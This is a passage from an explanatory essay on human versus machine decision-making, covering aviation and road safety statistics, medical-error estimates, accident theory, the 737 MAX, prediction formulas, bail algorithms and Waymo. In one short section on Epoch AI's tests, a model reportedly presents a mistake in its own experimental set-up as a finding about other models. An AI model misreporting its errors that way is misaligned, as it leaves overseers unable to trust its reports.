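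Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes the fall in the rate to the new technology in each generation of aircraft, along with steady smaller improvements. Airbus has an interest in this explanation because it sells the new aircraft, but good examples support it. Since the 1970s, warning systems have alerted crews who are about to fly into the ground. Later, collision-avoidance systems began telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. Collision warnings also carry a small risk. Boeing's list for 2025 includes two flights on which someone was seriously injured when the aircraft responded to one.

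Other improvements changed what people do. US Army pilots adopted the checklist after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had left the controls locked. From around 1980, airlines trained captains to listen to their crews and junior officers to speak up. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses so that others can remove hazards before they kill anyone. Engineers also made engines more reliable, and airports can make accidents less deadly. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and AviationPros reports that rigid obstacles near runways sometimes made survivable accidents worse.

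These changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Still, the record shows that a technology can become more complex while its accidents become rarer. It gives some support to automation, but also to training and checklists. Aviation is also a favourable case, because few other industries learn from their failures so thoroughly. Independent investigators study its serious accidents, and regulators can make every airline act on the findings.

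### The last failure before a crash

The most quoted evidence of human incompetence on the roads is the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen. In NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018), the driver accounts for 94% of these reasons, and the vehicle, the environment and unknown reasons account for about 2% each.

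The agency warned that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Suppose a driver turns across traffic at a junction where a hedge hides oncoming cars. The investigator may record that the driver misjudged a gap, but cutting the hedge or building a roundabout could prevent the next crash. The investigators also inspected vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could spot a worn tyre more easily than a fault inside the steering.

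Even if the percentage measures drivers' mistakes, it cannot show whether drivers are getting worse. Suppose drivers' errors cause 70 crashes in a town and vehicle faults cause 30. Ten years later, better driving has cut the crashes caused by drivers to 35, and better engineering has cut those caused by vehicle faults to 5. The drivers' share has risen from 70% to 87.5%, although they now cause half as many crashes. As machines become more reliable, human error can account for a larger share of accidents even while it causes fewer of them.

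In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the separate federal board that investigates transport accidents, called the continued use of the figure "dangerous". Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* notes that NHTSA's website had used it in a section promoting automated vehicles. The figure does not measure the benefit of these vehicles, since a driverless car may avoid some human mistakes and make others of its own. NHTSA removed the figure within days, Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reports, and the transport department adopted an approach that also relies on roads and vehicles for safety.

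### From a dozen deaths to a quarter of a million

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, famously estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. It took rates from two studies in which reviewers had searched patients' records for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness. It applied those rates to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997.

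The upper figure comes from New York records for 1984. Adverse events occurred in 3.7% of admissions, 13.6% of those events led to death, and reviewers attributed 58% of the events to preventable errors. Multiplying 33.6 million admissions by these three percentages gives about 98,000 deaths. The lower figure comes from Colorado and Utah in 1992, where adverse events were less common and only 6.6% of them led to death.

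The weakest step is the judgement that an error was preventable and that preventing it would have saved the patient. *How many deaths are due to medical error* (2000) confirmed that the two studies support the rates of adverse events, but found less clear support for the claim that about half of those events were preventable. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer then had doctors review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the doctors thought the best care might have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and would probably or definitely have prevented 6%.

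But California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that when one doctor blamed an error for a death, most of the other reviewers almost always disagreed. Hayward and Hofer concluded that with the best care only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for at least three months in good health. They put the national figure at 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, though Hayward stressed that this was only an estimate.

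Fifteen years later, Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, arrived at a much larger total. They averaged the rates of preventable death from four earlier sources (0.71%, 0.62%, 1.13% and 0.38% of admissions) and got 0.71%. Applied to the 35,416,020 US hospital admissions of 2013, this rate gives 251,454 deaths, enough to make medical error the country's third leading cause of death. They thought the true number was higher, because medical records omit some errors and their sources covered only deaths in hospital.

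Makary and Daniel's estimate of 219,579 deaths depended on a few patients. Government reviewers had examined 838 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They linked 12 deaths to adverse events, or 1.4% of the stays, and judged 44% of all adverse events preventable. Makary and Daniel multiplied the two percentages to get 0.62% and applied that rate to the whole country, which gives about 18,000 deaths for each of the 12 that the reviewers found.

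Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, objected that the estimate used no new data and applied death rates from older patients to patients of all ages. Childbirth is the most common reason for a hospital stay in the United States, and mothers and newborns face a much lower risk. The original studies also had no stated method for deciding whether an error had caused a death. For example, a patient dying of sepsis may get a rash from the wrong antibiotic and die a week later of organ failure unrelated to the rash.

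About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so the estimate implies that error kills more than a third of them. In the largest study designed to identify preventable deaths, reviewers judged 3.6% of hospital deaths more likely than not to have been avoidable. On that basis, Shojania and Dixon-Woods put the total at around 25,000, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's. This may be somewhat low, because reviewers working from records can miss a wrong diagnosis. Shojania had earlier estimated that in about 5% of hospital deaths, doctors missed a diagnosis that might have changed the outcome if they had made it.

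### Is medical harm increasing?

The difference between 98,000 and 251,454 comes from the sources and methods used, so it is not evidence of a steep rise. The same problem affects comparisons of non-fatal harm. *Adverse Event Rates Still High Among Hospitalized Patients* (2023) reports that a study led by David W. Bates, a professor at Harvard Medical School, found at least one adverse event in 24% of 2,809 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. That is more than six times New York's rate in 1984, but researchers had become better at finding adverse events since then.

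Studies that repeat the same measurement are more useful. A federal study of nearly 245,000 patients tracked 21 kinds of adverse event from 2010 to 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital care was getting safer before pandemic hit, study shows* reports that the rates fell by 31% to 39% among patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery, and were stable among patients with other conditions. Federal inspectors found less progress among Medicare patients. ACP Hospitalist's *One quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm* (2022) reports that 27% of those in hospital in October 2008 suffered harm, compared with about a quarter in the inspectors' later review.

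Evidence from death certificates is mixed. Sunshine, Meo and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Adverse Effects of Medical Treatment With Mortality*, estimated that deaths due mainly to such effects rose from 4,180 in 1990 to 5,180 in 2016. But the population also grew and aged, and the age-adjusted death rate fell by 21.4%, though the fall could have been as small as 1.3% or as large as 32.2%. Oura and Sajantila (2022), in *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients*, found that deaths from these events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019, roughly doubling in five years.

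Such a fast rise could reflect worse care or a change in what doctors write on death certificates. Makary and Daniel had already complained that certificates often leave out errors. Many of the deaths Sunshine and colleagues counted were also not clearly due to mistakes. Only 8.5% fell into the category most likely to represent error, which includes wrong doses and accidental cuts. Medicine still harms many patients, but these records do not show that medical workers make more errors as treatment becomes more complex.

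### Whose error is it?

Some researchers question whether counting "human error" is useful. Donald Norman, an American psychologist who studies design, argued in *The Design of Everyday Things* that when many people make the same mistake with a device, the designer is usually to blame. In the Second World War, for example, American bomber pilots sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps, dropping the aircraft onto its belly. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and felt alike. Putting a small wheel on one and a wedge on the other helped pilots tell them apart by touch.

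The British psychologist James Reason extended this idea from equipment to organisations. In *Human Error* (1990), he separated the mistakes people make just before an accident from older weaknesses, such as poor maintenance or too few staff. He later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. A tired nurse may pick up the wrong drug, for instance, but the patient comes to harm only if the two drugs have similar labels and nobody checks the dose. Dismissing the nurse would not change the labels or ensure that someone checks the dose.

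Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, treats "human error" as the start of an investigation rather than its conclusion. People usually do what seems sensible given what they can see and what they are trying to achieve. In his view, investigators should find out why the action made sense at the time, because the next person in that position may well do the same.

This approach can go too far, since some workers really are careless, and almost any accident can be traced back to a distant budget decision. Reason himself later worried that investigators were looking too far back. Designers and managers are also people, so blaming them still attributes the accident to human error. They may have a competence gap too, but replacing the operator with a machine would not close it.

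The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He thought some systems would have serious accidents however good their operators were. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack for recovery. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much.

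Perrow also saw a conflict in how to run these systems. When parts interact unexpectedly, people on site need the freedom to work out what is happening, but tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control. Adding a safety device may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly, check one another's work and let the person with the most knowledge take charge in an emergency. Aviation's safety record supports their view, since Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems. But he called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, and he did not claim they were frequent. A falling accident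 rate therefore cannot refute his theory, which makes it hard to test.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, it added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, without a command from the pilots. The program used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift.

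On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read far too high. The program reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain raised it more than twenty times, but the program kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off the program on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

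Better-prepared pilots could have stopped the program by cutting the power to the motor that moves the tail. A different Lion Air crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before it crashed. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and they turned the power back on. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual and had assumed that crews would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. American investigators found that Boeing had not tested this assumption against all the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time.

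Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the program's design, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. An investigator who recorded only the last failure might have blamed the pilots alone. The accident was more avoidable than Perrow's theory might suggest, because engineers could have foreseen that a single sensor would fail. Boeing's fix was fairly simple. The program now compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and cannot overpower the pilots.

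The program worked as designed. With only one sensor, it could not distinguish a stall from a broken instrument. Ashby's law places this kind of limit on any controller. Automation had shifted the critical mistake from pilots to designers, and every aircraft of the type then carried it. A separate worry is that automation may also leave pilots with too little practice.

Even so, the MAX has a better safety record than the early jets. Boeing calculates 0.27 fatal losses of an aircraft per million departures for the MAX, against 3.04 for a group of retired airliners, mostly early types, from the Comet to the first 747s. A modern airliner can have a disastrous flaw and still be much safer than older aircraft that were easier to understand.

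### More to learn before starting

The best support for the idea that competence is falling behind comes from research on inventors. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the American economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer or specialise, but specialists need colleagues who know the rest.

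Jones found signs of all three in patent records. Over time, inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams. In related research, he found that Nobel Prize winners and other great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

This is better evidence than a poll of managers, because it tracks measurable changes over decades. But Jones studied people who create technology, and a pilot can fly an aircraft without mastering all the science behind it. Starting later also doesn't show that people make mistakes more often. Inventors may start later partly because employers demand more qualifications, whether or not the work requires them.

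Specialists can keep up with a complex technology as a group, even as each understands a smaller part of it, provided they tell one another what matters. The specialists working on the 737 MAX failed to do this. Boeing made the flight-control program more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators later found that the American officials who certified the aircraft had not fully understood the program. Boeing's engineers knew how far it could move the tail, but the pilots who would have to counteract it did not know it existed.

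## When do machines decide better than people?

The argument from complexity works only if machines make fewer errors than people on the same decisions. Psychologists were testing this before most offices had a computer. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of experts, such as psychiatrists and parole officers, with those a clerk could make by putting facts about a person into a formula. He found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would succeed in training, recover from a mental illness or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

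*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared formulas with expert judgment. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not help the experts much, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

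When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice because it costs almost nothing to use. The philosophers Bishop and Trout concluded that experts should sometimes hand their cases over to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the answer.

### Forty couples out of forty-two

Statisticians normally give a formula the weights that best fit past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that much cruder weights often work. His best-known example predicts whether a couple is happily married by subtracting the number of times they argue from the number of times they have sex. A couple who had sex nine times and argued four times in a month would score 5, which predicts a happy marriage, while a couple with three and seven would score −4, which predicts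 an unhappy one.

In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the formula was right for 40 of 42 couples (95%). Guessing that every couple was happy would have been right for 30 (71%). The sample was tiny, though later small studies had similar results, and the formula was not tested against marriage counsellors.

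Dawes also reported comparisons with human judges. In one, people tried to predict the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten pieces of information. The correlation between their predictions and the real grades was 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Putting the ten items on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights produced a correlation of 0.60.

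Formulas do better partly because they are consistent. An admissions tutor may be impressed by a reference letter in the morning and barely glance at a similar one in the afternoon, but a formula gives the same file the same score every time. Researchers could measure how much this mattered by building a formula that imitated each judge's way of weighing the evidence. These formulas applied the judges' weightings consistently, and in the Illinois contest they reached 0.50, beating the judges themselves.

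Fixed weights also prevent an expert from giving too much importance to a vivid detail. Meehl recognised that they can also miss a decisive fact. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Friday nights. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can do better than the formula. Experts are right to look for such exceptions, but they tend to see too many, and each false one makes their predictions worse.

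One reason to use equal weights in a formula is that precise weights can fit chance patterns in old data that will not recur. *Psychological AI*, an article on building algorithms from findings about human thinking, describes a method that selects a few useful facts, calculates their weights and then rounds them, giving up some precision to predict better. People still have to choose which facts to include and whether each one counts for or against, so even the simplest formula depends on someone's knowledge of the subject.

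Comparisons between people and machines can mislead if one side is more cautious than the other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A formula flags 300 patients for further tests and misses two of the 50, while a doctor sends 150 and misses eight. The doctor might have missed as few by sending 300, so a fair test of skill has to make both sides equally cautious. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributed the differences it found between doctors and formulas mainly to different thresholds for further testing. The better choice then depends on how the harm of a missed diagnosis compares with the harm of a false alarm.

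### Bail in New York

The best-known modern test involves judges. Soon after an arrest, a judge in New York City decides whether the defendant can go home or may have to wait in jail for trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whose cases required such a decision. Judges released nearly three-quarters of them, and about 15% of those released missed court.

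The researchers trained a program on part of these records and tested it on other defendants. It used the current charge, the defendant's age and any earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, but not race. It combined many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors.

It is hard to compare a program's decisions with a judge's because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Suppose a judge jails a young man with a short record because he seems confused and has nowhere to live. The program has only the record, so it treats him like other young men with short records. Judges released most of them, and most of those released came back. If the judge was right about him, the program would release a man who was likely to disappear, and the mistake would never show up in the data.

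Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the differences between judges. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 12 miss court. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and selects the ten riskiest for jail, which leaves 80 released, as many as the strict judge released. If six of those ten were among the 15 who missed court, only nine of the remaining 80 missed it, so the program has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison requires no guesses about outcomes, because all 90 defendants were actually released.

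In the real data, too, the program chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. But this method can only test the program when it jails more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of letting the program reconsider every defendant, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved roughly like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates.

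The judges made some large mistakes, releasing nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released missed court. The researchers also built a program that predicted what judges would do, and it made better decisions than the judges did, as the imitation judges had at Illinois. What the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

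A judge who cares about something other than missed court dates can make a decision that looks like an error but isn't one. For example, a judge may release a high-risk mother of small children because jail would do her family great harm. The economist Ashesh Rambachan looked for mistakes that no consistent preference for leniency or strictness could explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that people in general are bad at this kind of prediction, so the task is hard even for experienced judges.

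### What judges did with the scores

The gains in New York were simulated. The results were much smaller where real judges received risk scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a score. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

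Judges do respond to the advice in some cases. Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 50% more common. Albright attributes this to the judge's concern for reputation. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. Lucien Kalfon complained about this excuse in 1980, although here it may have kept some people out of jail.

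In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. The score came from a simple points system with fixed rules, so the result does not contradict the New York simulation, which used a more powerful program. But it does show that whether an algorithm beats a judge depends on the algorithm and the court, so each new pairing needs its own test.

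### When cost stands in for illness

Even an accurate program can make bad decisions if it predicts a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. A court that wants to prevent crime, for example, may use a program that predicts arrests. But arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so two equally law-abiding defendants can receive different scores because one lives on a heavily policed street.

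Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the most famous case in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. To find these patients, many used software that predicted the cost of each person's care over the following year. Cost is easy to measure, and sick people usually cost more.

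Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. The first sees several specialists, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The second cannot easily take time off work or get to a clinic, so his care costs $7,000. If the software predicts both costs perfectly, it ranks the first patient higher, although they are equally ill and the second may need more help.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

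The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In a comparison like those Meehl collected, it might well have beaten a panel of doctors and counted as further evidence for formulas. The bias came from the target, which people had chosen and could change. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined cost with a measure of health, the bias fell by 84%.

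A doctor choosing patients for extra help might also have overlooked those who seldom came in. The software repeated one such error at every hospital that used it. But it also left a record that outsiders could examine, and they could test a replacement on the same patients.

### Do people and machines do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, as they should if machines are consistent and people notice exceptions such as a broken leg. Their paper, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI.

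Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 69% of the time, less than the AI alone. In another, on distinguishing bird species, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. A person who is good at the task can probably tell when the AI is wrong, while a weaker one overrules it when it is right or accepts its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias.

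Pairs tended to lose accuracy when they had to choose between fixed options, as in a diagnosis or a forecast, and did better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, though. The experiments also used older AI systems, and in most of them the AI advised a person on every case rather than dividing the work with them. The average result is therefore little help in judging whether a bank could let its program settle routine applications and send the unusual ones to an officer.

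If a bank's lending program is much better than its loan officer at judging applications, giving the officer a veto to improve accuracy may instead lower the number of right decisions. The bank may still have a good reason to keep the officer, such as letting applicants explain circumstances the program has no data on.

### 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest public record of machines making decisions that can kill people. By the company's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one in the driver's seat by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

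The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would be expected to have, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid many crashes at intersections but can do less to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind.

Waymo calculated the human rate from police reports, then raised it to account for unreported crashes. It assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The company also adjusted for its cars spending more time in some districts than in others. The human rate is an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Waymo's advantage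 over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher. These rates are based on 64 crashes and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Nobody can say how safe other companies' cars are, because those companies don't publish their mileage.

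Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets.

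Most human drivers would understand at once why police cars were blocking the road. The incident shows that a machine can be much safer than people in situations it encounters every day and still behave strangely in rare ones. It would not appear in a count of injuries, and it does not invalidate the safety record on city streets.

### Sixty-five per cent of a job

Success is often harder to judge in office work than in driving, where the car has a destination and a crash is easy to recognise. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested leading models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results with the checklists it would apply to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026, reported that the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met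 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up. Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its own work.

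The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but when analysing a data centre, two of the Claude models matched what Epoch expects of a contractor. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An organisation that let these models check their own work would therefore miss many faults.

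The test covered a few tasks at one small organisation, whose staff wrote the checklists and did the grading. The best score rose by 17 points in a month, so the shortfall may not last. For now, a manager who delegates this kind of work needs someone who can recognise a bad result.

### What makes a decision suitable for a machine?

Machines do best when the outcome is clear, somebody records it soon, and future cases resemble past ones. Driving in a familiar city meets all three conditions fairly well. A crash is plainly bad, the car's sensors record it immediately, and the streets change slowly. Bail decisions meet them less well, since it can take months to learn whether a defendant comes to court, and nobody ever learns what the jailed defendants would have done. A research plan may look good for years before anyone can tell whether it is good.

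These conditions also help people, so they do not by themselves explain why a machine would decide better. An earlier experiment found that members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that draws on more than 130 variables and that American courts have used for over a million defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. But algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially wide when participants were no longer told after each prediction whether it was right.

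Real judges seldom get such immediate answers. The machine's advantage may therefore be greatest where somebody keeps good records but the decision-maker rarely sees them. If so, showing judges what happened to the people they released might close part of the gap without a machine.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions when their surroundings are regular and they have enough chances to learn the regularities. Firefighters and nurses may have both, but stock pickers usually don't. Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to beat people in two settings. In one, the clues are too weak for people to detect or use consistently, as with bail decisions. In the other, the task is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses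 of attention, as on an ordinary drive.

Stability is the easiest condition to lose. In 2008 Google began estimating the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. People's searches had changed, partly because Google had altered the search engine and its suggested searches. Dubarle's 1948 objection applies here in a mild form, since nobody was trying to outwit the program. Loan applicants have a much stronger reason to learn what a program rewards and to supply it.

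The evidence for machines is strongest when a decision recurs thousands of times and its results can be counted, whether or not it is complex. Bail decisions, for example, meet these conditions even though they can involve many factors. The editors of *The Futurist* expected complexity to drive people towards machines, but some complex decisions are rare and hard to judge. A government considering whether to join a currency union has few past cases to learn from, and its citizens may still disagree thirty years later about whether it chose well. The success of formulas with parole and grades is little reason to expect a machine to do better than people with such a decision.

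## Do networked teams decide better than individuals?

The 2007 forecast counted networked teams of people among its nonhuman decision-makers, and there is a serious argument for doing so. In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) argues that people have been building artificial decision-makers since the seventeenth century, in the form of modern states and corporations. He starts with the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man and compared it to a watch. The state's parts are people, but it keeps working when those people change. The same design has produced prosperity in countries as different as Denmark and South Korea.

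A group can make a decision that most of its members reject. For example, three officers on a lending committee agree to lend only if the applicant can afford the repayments and the house is worth enough. Ann thinks both conditions hold. Ben doubts that the house is worth enough, and Carla doubts that the applicant can afford the repayments. If they vote on the loan, they refuse it by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the committee lends the money. The outcome depends on the voting procedure, so it makes some sense to say that the committee, not its members, decided.

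Runciman does not think this makes groups wise. States can do more than individuals, but on his reading of Hobbes, "the state is no smarter than the rest of us". Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members. If he was right, handing decisions to a network does not narrow a competence gap.

### 101 voters

The classic argument that groups can be smarter than individuals comes from the French mathematician Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his 1785 theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes competent, independent voters.

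Suppose 101 people vote on whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each is right 55% of the time, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101,

or about 84%. Three such voters would reach only 57%, while 1,001 would exceed 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of the 101 is right just 16% of the time, and adding voters makes the result worse.

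Independence matters as much as competence. If all 101 voters copy one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. Most real groups fall somewhere between this and full independence. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives a rough estimate of how much information a group loses when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between voters' errors is r, n voters provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

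*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) describes a tension between the two assumptions, competence and independence. People often become more competent by reading the same reports and consulting the same experts, which also makes their mistakes more alike. A computer network strengthens both effects, because it spreads good evidence and makes copying easy.

### Prices and superforecasters

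Prediction markets are designed to reward people for contributing what they know. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Someone with good reason to believe the probability is 75% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders who buy only because the price is rising add no information, and neither do programs that merely react to one another.

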